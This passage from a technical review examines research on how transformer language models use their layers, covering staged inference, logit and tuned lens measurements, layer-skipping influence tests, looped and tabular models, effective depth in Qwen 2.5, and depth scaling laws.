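In roughly the last tenth of the network, prediction neurons become less common, and suppression neurons outnumber them. The provisional prediction still moves closer to the final one, in some models faster than before, and the MLPs make larger updates. Lad and colleagues infer a separate stage in which the network removes obsolete features and lowers the scores of unlikely tokens.

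They tested this by running five consecutive layers twice each. Repeating blocks in the second half of the network consistently lowered the entropy of the final prediction, and lowered it more than repeating earlier blocks did.

Lower entropy is expected if late layers mostly write directly into the scores, whether they promote or suppress tokens. Suppose two candidates differ by 2 points, which gives the leader 88 percent of the probability. If repeating the layers doubles the gap to 4 points, either by raising the leader or by lowering its rival, the leader gets 98 percent. The second half of the network also includes the prediction-ensembling stage, so the experiment doesn't isolate suppression. The improvement on benchmarks from repeating layers at 80 to 90 percent of the depth is better evidence that late layers refine predictions, since merely making the model more confident wouldn't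 correct its answers.

Suppression does not always remove noise. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLPs in a Chinchilla model normally lower the score of the leading answer, which makes the prediction less sharp. This is consistent with the account of Lad and colleagues, who also credit suppression neurons with adjusting the model's confidence. "Sharpening" describes the average drop in entropy, but not everything these neurons do.

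### Guess, then refine

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) divide the network differently. They used the tuned lens on GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. On Wikipedia text, Pythia's top prediction after the first layer was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75 percent of the time, compared with only about a third of the time for its final prediction. By the last layer, around 80 percent of these early choices had changed. Rare tokens that were the top choice after the first layer were almost always replaced.

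Gupta and colleagues call the early layers' predictions statistical guesses. The ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of the corpus, so one of them is a reasonable guess before the model has processed much context. Later layers use more context to replace these guesses with more suitable tokens.

However, the guess may come from the lens rather than the network. The tuned lens replaces the stream h with Ah + b before applying the output layer, and it is trained to bring the result as close as possible to the final prediction. If the stream at some layer held nothing useful, the lens could do no better than predict frequent tokens, and the constant b alone could produce that prediction. Gupta and colleagues report separate checks that the lens reflects information in the early layers. Their interpretation depends on these checks, because either explanation could account for the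 figures on frequent tokens.

On multiple-choice questions, the lens showed the letters A, B, C and D rising to the top ranks within the first half of the model, while later layers switched between them. In sentiment tasks, "positive" and "negative" rose first, and the model leaned towards "positive" on average until the last layer. In an experiment that didn't depend on the lens, Gupta and colleagues took the residual stream at the answer position from a sentiment question and inserted it at the same layer while Pythia 6.9B processed a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with one of the four letters when the insertion was early, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was late.

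The answer has to change at some depth, because an insertion before the first layer leaves the entire network to process the multiple-choice question, while an insertion after the last layer outputs the sentiment answer. The depth of the change closely matches the depth at which the tuned lens places the valid options in the top ranks. This match makes the lens more credible for this kind of task and counts against the idea that the first half of a network makes little progress towards a prediction. By the middle, the network has narrowed tens of thousands of tokens to a handful, even though the logit lens may still show a vague distribution.

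### Do the rival boundaries coincide?

The idea that language models work in stages predates the models in these studies. Its first major test case was BERT, which reads a whole sentence at once and fills in missing words. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, used probes to locate different kinds of linguistic information in BERT's layers. On average, parts of speech came first, followed by sentence structure, types of names, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Engineers had traditionally chained separate programs in much the same order. But Tenney and colleagues also found sentences for which the model revised an earlier decision using later information.

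Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined this work in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* and found the evidence for such a separation by layer inconclusive. They argued that an account of BERT's structure also had to include token positions. Their objection bears on the four stages too, since averaging the depth of each kind of information can suggest a cleaner division than the network has.

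More recent proposals rely less on linguistic categories. *Attention sinks and compression valleys in LLMs are two sides of the same coin* (Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes stages of mixing, compression and refinement, according to *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026). In the mixing stage, attention spreads information widely across tokens. In the compression stage, a few extremely large activations dominate the residual stream, so it varies in fewer effective directions. In the last stage, the network refines its prediction of the next token.

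In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng and colleagues reached an apparently opposite result about the middle of the network. They estimated intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways representations vary. According to the summary in *Transformer Stages* (Kowshik and Loftus, 2024), this number peaked in the middle layers of all five models tested, and the peak disappeared for random text. At the peak, probes recovered meaning and grammar more easily and surface features less easily. The two results may be compatible, because a few huge components can dominate the overall variation while finer differences between texts spread over many directions. Even so, "compression" and "expansion" are clearly not two names for the same middle stage.

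| Division | Early layers | Around the middle | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lad and colleagues | Assemble words, then build features | Begin to turn features into predictions | Suppress unlikely tokens |
| Gupta and colleagues | Make frequent guesses and collect valid options | Finish collecting options | Choose between options |
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | Mix information across tokens | Compress the stream | Refine the prediction |
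| Cheng and colleagues | Lower intrinsic dimension | Peak in dimension | Lower intrinsic dimension |

The boundaries coincide only loosely. Every division has a change near the middle, and Csordás and colleagues also report a transition there. But compression and the peak in dimension are centred where Lad and colleagues draw a boundary. The scheme of guessing and refining has no clear counterpart to the boundary between detokenization and feature engineering, or to the start of residual sharpening. Blayney and colleagues note that Llama-type models can mix heavily in the middle layers as well as the early ones. The studies used different measures and only some of the same models, so their agreement supports a broad change with depth much more than it supports exactly four stages.

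### Stages inside a loop

Looped models can separate a layer's position from its weights because they run the same group of layers several times in one forward pass. For example, a group of four layers that runs eight times provides 32 successive steps with only four sets of weights. Blayney and colleagues found that the stages usually recur within each loop. If the stages depended on total depth, they would be spread across the loops, with early stages in the first loops and late stages in the last.

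They measured mixing by how evenly each token's attention spreads over the positions available to it. For a token at position i, their score divides the entropy of its attention weights by log i, the maximum possible entropy. With four positions available, equal weights score 1, equal weights on two positions score 0.5, and all the weight on one position scores 0. They also trained a probe at every layer to answer science questions, and used the logit lens to track how well the provisional prediction did on the same questions.

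In Ouro, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained with loops from the start, the mixing profile of a single loop resembled that of an entire ordinary Llama model. Parcae, another model trained with loops, matched a control that went through the layers only once. Llama models converted to looping after training kept the stages of the original model. This is less surprising, because separate layers before and after the loop handled the first and last stages, while the loop repeated the middle ones. Across the models, the probe generally did best in the middle of a loop, and the provisional prediction improved towards the end of the loop.

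Some of this repetition follows from the design. In the converted Llama, Parcae and a fourth model, Huginn, the stream soon returns to nearly the same state at the same point in each loop. Since the weights are also the same, the attention patterns have to repeat. The stronger finding is that Ouro and Parcae learned to arrange the work inside one loop much as an ordinary network arranges it over its full depth, although their training did not require it.

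Huginn is an exception. Its mixing profile did not resemble that of any known ordinary model, which Blayney and colleagues attribute to a design that rescales the residual stream at every layer and prevents very large activations. Its representations became steadily more useful to the probe over about the first ten loops and then levelled off, which looks more like refinement across loops than a repeat of every stage in each loop. The sequence of stages is therefore common in these models, but a transformer can work without it.

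Stages can also recur, rather than information moving only once from words to meanings to predictions. Ouro has no separate final layers, so each loop has to end close to a prediction. In later loops, the early layers move the residual stream away from that prediction, undoing some late-stage work so that the network can repeat the middle stages. The rest of the loop then restores the prediction.

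The stages can also break down. When Blayney and colleagues ran Ouro for more loops than in training, its mixing profile drifted. To test the cause, they built small versions of Parcae in which one number, ρ, set how much of the old stream each loop carried forward. They trained these models with about 8 loops on average and never more than 16. With ρ at 0.25, the stages stayed in place for up to 128 loops. With ρ at 1, the stream kept growing, the stages drifted, and predictions got worse beyond the trained range. A stage therefore depends on the kind of input its layers receive as well as on their weights.

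### Models that read tables

Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, looked for the four stages in six transformers that work on tables. These models receive rows with known labels, such as customers labelled by whether they cancelled a contract, and predict the labels of new rows. They have no word pieces to join and no next token to predict, so if stages appear in them, the stages can't all result from the structure of language.

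Rezaei Balef and colleagues found stages in tabular models, but had to rename most of them. The first maps the encoded table into a form that later layers can use. The second builds features and labels, the third improves the prediction, and the last calibrates it. The third stage was clear only in two versions of TabPFN. Removing the last layer usually did less harm than in language models, while swapping layers did more. This might mean that the layers depend more closely on their neighbours, but the researchers also point out that a swap disturbs two layers at once.

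The two models that best tolerated the loss of early layers both process the table more thoroughly than the others before it reaches the main stack of layers. This fits the view that a transformer's first layer is indispensable mainly when it has to translate its input. It also suggests that a component outside the stack can perform one of the stages.

The experiment also shows how much a stage can depend on the decoder used to measure it. Rezaei Balef and colleagues trained a separate decoder for every layer to turn its internal representations into predictions. These decoders performed well from early layers on, while the original decoder did so only much later. In the third stage, the original decoder was still improving after the separate ones had stopped. Those layers were therefore mostly converting an already readable prediction into the format of the final decoder. If prediction ensembling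 in language models includes similar conversion, the falling logit-lens curves overstate how much those layers determine the prediction.

In a final test, Rezaei Balef and colleagues trained one layer to run up to six times in a row. It performed almost as well as a six-layer model of the same design and much better than one layer used once. Repeating the layer helped, but using different weights at each step added little, as the refinement view would predict. The models were small, and the researchers caution that the result may not extend to larger ones.

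### Single tokens and dependence between stages

A smooth average can also hide abrupt changes in individual predictions. Suppose each token's provisional prediction diverges from the final one by 8 bits until a single layer reduces the divergence to zero, and that this layer is equally likely to be any from 17 to 32. The average divergence will then fall by half a bit per layer across the second half of the network, which looks like gradual refinement even though each prediction changed in a single layer.

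Predictions for different tokens settle at different depths. In the models that Gupta and colleagues examined, punctuation and function words such as "the" and "of" reached the top ranks much earlier than nouns, verbs and adjectives. In correct answers of several tokens, the first token needed the most depth. After "The Statue of Liberty is located in", the model has to predict "New", but "York" and "City" are easy to predict once "New" is in the text. The same layers can therefore be finishing an easy prediction at one position while still building features at another.

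Lad and colleagues accept much of this. They describe the boundaries as approximate, allow that several stages may occur within one layer, and say that the hypothesis captures aggregate trends, while individual tokens may follow different paths. These concessions let the hypothesis accommodate many counterexamples, which makes it harder to refute. A prediction neuron in an early layer, or a head that joins word pieces in a late one, would count only as overlap between stages unless the averages also changed.

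The hypothesis also implies that the third stage depends on the second, since it is supposed to convert features that the second has built. The measurements show where the features and predictions appear, but not whether the predictions depend on the features. Suppose a model reads "the robbed bank" and a late neuron raises the score of "vault". The neuron may be using the financial sense of "bank" that middle layers have worked out, or it may be responding directly to "robbed". The probe's peak depth, the entropy curve and the neuron counts would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers could replace the middle-layer representation of "bank" with one from a sentence about a river and check whether the score of "vault" drops.

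Busigin and Pinter's patching connects two steps in this way, but both steps are inside the first stage. Gupta and colleagues made their insertions later in the network, but they replaced the entire vector at the answer position. That vector contained the collected options and everything else the earlier layers had written there, so the result can't show which part the later layers used.

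## Do later layers build on what earlier layers computed?

Replacing a whole vector in the middle of a network shows that later layers use something in it, but not which earlier layers supplied it. To test this, Csordás and colleagues skip one layer at a time and measure how much each later layer's contribution changes. In Llama 3.1 70B, an open model with 80 layers, skipping a layer in the first half changes later contributions considerably, but skipping one in the second half changes them little. The model doesn't appear to use more layers for harder questions, so the researchers conclude that it doesn't solve problems by composing the answers to sub-questions. The evidence for a difference between the two halves is fairly good, but the experiments don't fully support the conclusion about composition.

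### Measuring one layer's influence on another

A layer's contribution is the vector that its attention and MLP together add to the residual stream, Δₗ = hₗ₊₁ − hₗ. Csordás and colleagues run a prompt and record every contribution. They then run the same prompt with layer s skipped and record the new contributions, Δ′ₗ. The influence of layer s on a later layer l is

‖Δₗ − Δ′ₗ‖ / ‖Δₗ‖

where ‖·‖ means the length of a vector. If layer l normally adds a vector of length 10 and the skip changes it by a vector of length 3, the influence is 0.3. A value of 0 means that layer l adds the same vector either way, and a value of 1 means that the change is as large as the contribution itself.

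This gives a value for every token. Csordás and colleagues keep only the largest across all tokens and prompts, because a late layer might matter only on the rare tokens that require a deep computation. Most of their results come from ten GSM8K math word problems. They chose math because earlier studies had found it the most sensitive to damaged layers.

The measure includes indirect effects. If layer 10 changes layer 11, which changes layer 30, then layer 10 influences layer 30 even if layer 30 never uses layer 10's output directly.

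A second version of the test measures only the effect on future tokens. It skips layer s at a randomly chosen position and all positions before it, then measures the change at the positions after it. Any change means that attention in some later layer carried forward information that depended on layer s. A reusable result, such as a subtotal in a word problem, should produce this effect.

### The transition near the middle

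Several measurements change at about the same depth in Llama 3.1 70B. One is the length of each contribution relative to the stream. It stays fairly steady through the first half of the layers, then drops sharply, especially for attention, and rises again only in the last few layers. Some decline is normal as the stream grows. If all updates had equal length and were orthogonal, the relative contribution of layer l would shrink as 1/√l, but that is a fall of only 12 percent from layer 35 to layer 45, too little to explain the sharp drop.

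The cosine similarity between a contribution and the stream changes sign at the same place. It is mostly positive in the early layers, then largely negative for the rest of the first half, which suggests that layers are erasing some of what the stream contains. From the middle onwards it is positive, so layers strengthen what is already there. However, the sign may describe only a small part of an update. A layer that removes 1 unit along the stream and writes 5 new units at right angles to it has a cosine similarity of about −0.2, although most of its update is new.

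In the skipping test, removing a layer from the second half of the model has little effect on what later layers contribute, but it changes the output probabilities about as much as removing an earlier layer does. The second half also has almost no effect on future tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top. The logit lens prediction starts to approach the final one around the midpoint. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the first half gathers and combines information, while the second half refines the prediction for the current token.

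"Refines" may be the wrong word for what layers in the second half do if it means correcting an estimate, because skipping one correcting layer should change what the next one does. Layers in the second half affect the output but hardly affect each other, so their contributions look more like separate votes. They still depend on the first half, since skipping early layers changes what later ones add.

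The 8B, 405B and instruction-tuned 70B versions of Llama 3.1 show the same pattern. The pattern is weaker in Qwen 3 8B and 14B. In Qwen 3 32B, the earlier layers hardly build on each other's results from previous tokens, and a single layer, at around layer 40 of 64, collects most of the information from earlier positions, so a serial first half is not a general property of language models. The published version of the study also covers OLMo 2, a third open family.

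*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applied the skipping test to models trained on protein sequences. In most of them, the later layers had the same weak influence, and in ESM2 this pattern became stronger as the models grew from 35 million to 15 billion parameters. In ESM3, skipping layers in the first half also had relatively little effect, so the two halves differed less.

One possible explanation for late layers having little influence is that their updates are small compared with what the stream already contains, not that training gave them a separate job. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models with 12 to 32 layers, keeping other settings fixed. The stream's variance grew with depth, and late layers came closer to passing on their input unchanged.

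Muhtar and colleagues also averaged the influence over all pairs of layers to get a "causal score", which fell as models got deeper. Part of this fall comes from the score's formula, which divides by the square root of the number of layers. Going from 12 layers to 32 would therefore lower the score by 39 percent even if the average influence stayed the same.

### What the influence measure can miss

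The drop in influence probably follows from the drop in contribution size. If the length of a layer's update is 2 percent of the stream's, skipping the layer changes the next layer's input by about 2 percent, and the next layer's output will usually change little.

The measure takes the maximum influence over tokens, so a low value in the second half means that influence was low on every token tested, which strengthens that result. A high value in the first half may come from a single unusual token, so it is weaker evidence that the first half is serial.

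An earlier layer can also strongly influence a later one without the later one building on its result. Patrawala and colleagues found that layers in Llama 3 often partly cancel the previous layer's update. Skipping the earlier layer leaves no update to cancel, so the later layer's contribution changes a lot.

The measure can also understate a narrow dependence. Suppose a late layer's contribution has length 1, and the part that raises the score of "Austin" has length 0.2 and is at right angles to the rest. If skipping an earlier layer removes exactly that part, the influence is only 0.2, even though the model may no longer answer "Austin".

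Ten prompts are also too few to reliably find rare mechanisms. If one problem in ten required a late layer to build on another late layer, a sample of ten would contain no such problem about 35 percent of the time. All ten prompts are arithmetic problems, so the layers could behave differently on other kinds of reasoning.

The test on future tokens is limited near the top of the network. The last layer can't affect later positions because no attention layer follows it to carry its output there. That doesn't explain the result for layer 45, which has 35 layers above it. But the test also keeps the text fixed, whereas during generation second-half layers help choose each token. They can therefore affect every later step through the text, even if no later layer uses their vectors.

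### Pairs of layers that do build on each other

Csordás and colleagues also measured direct effects. They subtracted one layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer and left everything in between unchanged. This rules out indirect effects, so a large change means the later layer uses the earlier one's output directly.

The resulting maps are sparse. Most pairs of layers interact weakly, but a few interact strongly, and the layers in these pairs may be far apart. Some of these effects cross from one token to a later one, as in induction heads. Reordering neighbouring layers could easily leave a distant pair intact.

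Later layers therefore sometimes build on earlier ones. Csordás and colleagues accept this, and say that known mechanisms combine simple operations into a larger one. They find evidence lacking for a more flexible kind of composition, in which the same mechanism sometimes produces the answer itself and sometimes passes its result to another mechanism. For example, the same lookup might answer "Which state is Dallas in?" directly and also supply Texas to a second lookup that finds Austin.

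### Do harder questions use more layers?

The serial picture predicts that later steps run in later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this on individual prompts with a method they call residual erasure. They replaced the residual stream at one token and one layer with an average over many GSM8K problems, left the other tokens alone, and measured how much the answer's probabilities changed. Repeating this for every token and layer shows up to which layer the network needs the information at each position.

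In an arithmetic problem given to Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the network. Numbers used in later steps of the calculation didn't matter for more layers than numbers used in earlier steps. The result was less clear for a two-hop factual question, but the second half of the network again had little effect. Integrated gradients, a method that uses gradients to estimate each token's effect on the answer, gave similar results. In Qwen 3 models, the tokens mattered for more layers, but tokens from later steps still didn't matter for longer than those from earlier steps.

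Residual erasure shows when the network has finished reading from a position, which may be before it finishes the calculation. Suppose a model computes 4 + 7 × 2. Attention could copy all three numbers to the answer position by layer 12, and the model could then multiply in layer 13 and add in layer 15. Erasing the original positions after layer 12 would change nothing, so all three numbers would seem to stop mattering at the same depth, even though the addition uses the result of the multiplication.

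To compare many questions, Csordás and colleagues reduced the influence measurements to a depth score,

d = Σ l·eₗ / Σ eₗ

where eₗ is the average influence of layer l on later layers at future tokens. They also calculated a version based on the change in future predictions. The score is the average layer number, weighted by influence. In a network of four layers with influences of 4, 3, 2 and 1, it is 2. If the influences are 1, 2, 3 and 4 instead, it is 3.

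They calculated the score for MATH, a set of mathematics problems sorted by difficulty, and for MQuAKE, a set of factual questions with known numbers of hops. They used 20 random examples for each difficulty level or number of hops. The score didn't rise with difficulty or the number of hops in Llama 3.1 or Qwen 3.

This is a real null result, but the score can miss changes in how the model uses its layers. Suppose the first 40 of 80 layers each have an influence of 1 and the rest have none. The score is then 20.5. If a harder question also makes layer 50 fully active, the score rises only to 21.2. Moving a step from layer 20 to layer 30 might not change the score, since both layers are already active for other tokens. Each influence is also a maximum over tokens, so a layer that matters for ten tokens can get the same value as one that matters for a single token.

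The score also counts only effects on later positions. If a model finds both Texas and Austin at the last token of the prompt, the score misses the connection between the two steps unless later tokens also use the results. In addition, MATH's difficulty levels needn't correspond to computation within a forward pass. A harder problem may simply need a longer written solution, with each token requiring about as much depth as in an easier one.

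### Fixed depth and composition

Csordás and colleagues write in their abstract that they "are unable to find evidence" of composition in multi-hop questions. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that no composition is happening and that models don't break problems into sub-problems. The abstract's more cautious wording fits the evidence better.

A network can compose steps and still use the same depth for every question. Suppose it always does a first lookup in layers 10 to 20 and a second in layers 20 to 30, whether or not the question needs both. It would then answer a two-hop question in two dependent steps, but the number of layers in use and the depth score could stay the same. The null result is evidence against a more flexible scheme, in which each additional hop uses additional layers. A fixed scheme would fail on long enough chains. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that they don't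 explain how models solve complex problems without using more depth.

Their training experiments show that ordinary transformers can learn to use more depth. Small models trained from scratch on arithmetic used more layers for later steps, and the effect was stronger in MoEUT, a design that reuses its layers. This evidence comes from inspecting four examples by eye, so it doesn't show how common the behavior is. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic also seemed to increase the influence of its later layers, but in individual problems the increase affected only the last one or two tokens before the answer.

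*When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) gives another example from small trained transformers. On one task, a model with several layers did better than the best strategy that doesn't adapt to what it has already found, so its later layers must have used intermediate results. It still did worse than the best adaptive strategy. On a simpler task, extra layers gave no advantage.

### Effective depth in Qwen 2.5

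Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the work to more model sizes, types of training and tasks. They studied Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, comparing three versions at each size: a base model, one trained to follow instructions, and one trained on long written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The tasks were the common-sense test HellaSwag, GSM8K, and AIME24, a set of high-school mathematics competition problems.

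They defined "effective depth", the point where a model stops building features and starts refining its prediction, in three ways. The first is the layer where the cosine similarity between contributions to the residual stream and the stream itself turns from negative to positive. The second is the layer where the KL divergence of the logit lens prediction from the final prediction falls below half its maximum. The third is the layer where the top five tokens of these two predictions first overlap by more than 0.3.

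By the cosine measure, this point came between 56 and 75 percent of the way through the network in all but one case, with no clear trend by model size. The models trained on long reasoning didn't use more depth than the others, so Hu and colleagues attribute those models' better reasoning to the longer text the models write. Hu and colleagues also conclude that effective depth stays largely the same as tasks get harder. The table lists the layers for three of the twelve models.

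| Model | Measure | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B (48 layers) | Cosine similarity | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | KL divergence | 40 | 40 | 42 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Token overlap | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B (64 layers) | Cosine similarity | 43 | 46 | 46 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | KL divergence | 60 | 57 | 59 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Token overlap | 61 | 59 | 60 |
| 32B trained on long reasoning | Cosine similarity | 42 | 42 | 46 |
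| 32B trained on long reasoning | KL divergence | 58 | 55 | 57 |
| 32B trained on long reasoning | Token overlap | 61 | 58 | 58 |

Estimates of effective depth depend far more on the measure than on the task. On HellaSwag, Qwen 2.5 32B has an effective depth of 43 layers by one measure and 61 by another, so effective depth can't be a literal count of useful layers.

The results for difficulty also vary more than the conclusion suggests. From HellaSwag to AIME24, the cosine measure rose in seven of the twelve models, by one to four layers, and fell in none. But the two logit-lens measures fell in all three 32B models. These results rule out a large, consistent increase but not a small one. The tasks also differ in the kind of text they contain, so even a clear trend might not have been due to difficulty. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. For the smallest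 model trained on long reasoning, the KL measure gave layer 1 on GSM8K but layers 20 and 24 on the other two tasks.

Averaging over all the tokens in an answer could also hide the few that need more depth. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured the layer at which the prediction for each token settles, meaning the first layer where it comes close to the final prediction. In an example from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, predictions for words like "and" and "is" settled early, while those for tokens after a plus or equals sign settled late.

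They then calculated the share of tokens in each answer that settled in roughly the last 15 percent of layers, and compared it with accuracy. Over 32 combinations of model and benchmark, the correlation averaged 0.69 but ranged from −0.66 to 0.98. Each correlation came from only five groups of answers, so it would have to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant. The measure also predicts which answers are correct, not how hard the questions are. This is evidence that tokens settle at different depths, but not that harder questions use more layers.

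### Family relationships in longer chains

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against a fixed depth. Models read short stories about families and completed a sentence such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's" with a word like "daughter". The task was harder when the chain connecting the two people had more relationships, from 2 to 10. Every answer was a single token, so the model couldn't write out intermediate steps and the researchers didn't have to average over a long answer.

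The tests covered open models with up to 14 billion parameters. In most of the smaller ones, accuracy measured with the logit lens began to rise at the same layer for short and long chains. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-4-Reasoning, it began to rise several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones.

A serial network should produce this gap, but differences in final accuracy could create part of it. Suppose a model ends up with 80 percent accuracy on short chains and 20 percent on long ones, and at every layer both have reached the same fraction of their final accuracy. When that fraction is a tenth, the model gets 8 of 100 short chains right but only 2 of 100 long ones, so accuracy on short chains seems to start rising earlier.

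Curth and colleagues also changed one relationship in a story and restored the original activation at one token and layer at a time. If restoring it at the changed word brings back the original answer, later tokens haven't yet taken up the new information. In longer stories, information left the changed word at earlier layers and usually reached the final token earlier too. An earlier start gives the network more layers to combine relationships, but the depth score increases only when influence shifts towards later layers, so it could fail to reflect this kind of adaptation or even fall because of it.

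These stories may not have required many serial steps, though. They originally contained only brothers and sisters, and changing one relationship made the answer "uncle" or "aunt". A model could find that answer by spotting the one non-sibling relationship, without working through the chain. In stories with more varied relationships, information still left the changed word earlier when the chain was longer, but it no longer reached the final token earlier.

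The effect became clearer after fine-tuning. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, either updating all the weights or using LoRA to adjust only the attention layers. With either method, the models started combining information earlier and finished later when chains were longer. When all the weights were updated, correct answers to longer chains also appeared at later layers, especially in larger models. These models could no longer produce ordinary text, and they did worse on chains of 11 to 15 relationships, possibly because they had already used all their depth.

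The LoRA models kept their general language ability and stayed accurate on longer chains, yet their answers appeared at about the same depth for every chain length. Longer stories contain a higher proportion of siblings, which usually leave the answer unchanged, so shortcuts may explain some of this accuracy. Curth and colleagues suggest that the need to model ordinary language limits how many layers are free for longer chains. If so, a pretrained model may use a nearly fixed depth because it has to preserve its language ability, even though the same architecture can learn to use more layers for harder problems.

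## What does extra depth buy?

Deeper language models tend to perform better. Csordás and colleagues compared 132 open base models from a public leaderboard and found that depth predicted their scores even after controlling for other measures of scale. But they found no sign that models use more layers for harder questions, so the extra layers may help in some other way. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* that most of these layers do similar work and reduce error by averaging.

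### Three uses for another layer

Liu and colleagues distinguish three ways a network could use its depth. In compositional assembly, extra layers build more abstract features from what earlier layers computed. In procedural assembly, the residual stream changes smoothly from input to prediction, and extra layers divide that change into finer steps. In ensemble averaging, many layers estimate the same quantity with different errors, which partly cancel. Ensemble averaging applies the ensemble idea of Veit and colleagues to layers instead of paths through the network.

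Averaging makes a definite prediction about the loss. Suppose that each of ℓ layers makes an estimate that is right on average but has an independent error with variance σ², and that each layer writes 1/ℓ of its estimate to the stream. The stream then holds the average estimate, whose expected squared error is

ℓ · σ²/ℓ² = σ²/ℓ

Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the part of the loss that comes from limited depth should also fall as 1/ℓ. Going from 24 to 48 layers would halve that part. If it is 0.10 at 24 layers, adding 24 layers would lower the loss by 0.05, and adding another 48 would lower it by only 0.025.

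This depends on the errors being independent. If the errors of any two layers have a correlation of 0.1, the squared error is σ²(0.1 + 0.9/ℓ), and going from 24 to 48 layers lowers it by only 14 percent.

On a smooth path, the error instead comes from curvature. Each layer takes a straight step of length about 1/ℓ along the curved path and misses by an amount proportional to 1/ℓ². If the misses point in unrelated directions, ℓ of them add up to about √ℓ/ℓ², and squaring this gives a loss that falls as 1/ℓ³. If they all point the same way, the loss falls as 1/ℓ². Doubling the depth would therefore cut the depth-limited loss to an eighth or a quarter. If depth helps through composition, there is no such general prediction, because the benefit of another level of abstraction depends on the data.

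### Small, even updates

Liu and colleagues ran about two million tokens of web text through Pythia models and measured the angle by which each layer rotated the residual stream. If layers built successive levels of abstraction, the stream should stop changing early for simple tokens and keep changing at greater depth for harder ones.

In the 24-layer Pythia 410M, the first and last layers turned the stream by almost 90 degrees. For 99.6 percent of tokens, each layer in between turned it by roughly 26 degrees. For the other 0.4 percent, the stream hardly changed in the middle layers. The tokens Liu and colleagues checked from this group were the first tokens of documents.

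The average angle in the middle layers also fell roughly as 1/ℓ in deeper Pythia models. This counts against the idea that a deeper model repeats the layers of a shallower one and then adds new kinds of computation. Qwen 2.5 and OPT models gave similar results, although several layers near the end of the OPT models seemed to do something different from the rest. Pythia's deeper models are mostly wider too, so depth may not be the only reason for the smaller angles.

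A similar angle at every layer shows that the layers change the residual stream by similar amounts, but they may still do different work. For example, one layer could write "Texas" to the stream and a later one could write "Austin", and each could turn it by 26 degrees.

Neighbouring updates were only weakly correlated, whereas successive steps along a smooth path should point in nearly the same direction. Averaging, in which the layers estimate the same thing, can work even when neighbouring updates look almost unrelated. If every update contains the same vector of length 1 plus an unrelated error of length 3, the cosine similarity between two updates is only 0.1, yet over 48 layers the shared part adds up to 48 and the errors to about 21. Weak correlations don't establish that the layers are averaging, though, because layers writing entirely different features would produce them too.

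### Fitting the loss to depth

To measure the effect of depth on loss, Liu and colleagues fitted the equation

L = a/m^α + b/ℓ^β + c/D^γ + L₀

where m is the model's width, ℓ its number of layers, D the number of training tokens and L₀ the loss that no model can avoid. Few families of models vary enough in both width and depth for such a fit. They used data that other researchers had extracted from the Chinchilla scaling study of 2022, and dropped the 40 points with the highest loss, most of them from early in training, which left 203.

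The estimated depth exponent β was 1.2 ± 0.3, or 1.1 ± 0.2 when the first and last layers, which behave differently, were left out of the count. Both estimates agree with the value of 1 that averaging predicts. The first is nearly three standard errors below 2 and six below 3. The equation's predictions were off by about 0.4 percent on average, even for points held out of the fit.

A good fit to the total loss doesn't guarantee that the equation assigns the right share to depth. In the Chinchilla models, depth rises with width, roughly as m^0.67, so a depth term of ℓ^−1.2 behaves like m^−0.8. That is close to the fitted width term of m^−0.98, and the fit has to separate two curves of nearly the same shape. The size of the uncertainty is also unclear. When Liu and colleagues repeated the fit on 200 random resamples of the data, β averaged 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02, a fifteenth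 of the standard error they report for the main fit. Both figures estimate how much β would vary with different data, so at least one of them must be wrong.

The form of the equation is also an assumption. Some theories predict that the depth term falls exponentially, but Liu and colleagues chose a power law, partly because loss follows a power law in the total number of parameters. Their result is consistent with that earlier law. A transformer has roughly 12m²ℓ parameters, so if α and β are both 1, width and depth should grow in proportion, and the loss from limited size should fall as the number of parameters to the power −1/3. The Chinchilla study measured an exponent of −0.34.

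Fahim and Karim (2026) reach a different conclusion in *The Depth Delusion*, based on 30 models with 17 million to 7 billion parameters. In their law, the best width grows with training compute C as C^0.34, but the best depth grows only as C^0.12, and adding layers beyond a critical depth raises the loss. In their main example, a 64-layer model with 6.38 billion parameters had a loss 0.12 higher than a 32-layer model with 6.86 billion. The deeper model must also have been narrower, so the example doesn't by itself show that adding layers does harm. The two laws still can't both be right, because in the equation of Liu and colleagues another layer always lowers the loss a little.

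### Students that imitate a deeper teacher

An exponent near 1 supports averaging only if the other regimes would give a different exponent. Liu and colleagues tested this by training student residual networks to reproduce the output probabilities of a 128-layer teacher network with random weights. The students had 6 to 48 layers and the same width as the teacher, so width couldn't limit them. None of the networks had attention.

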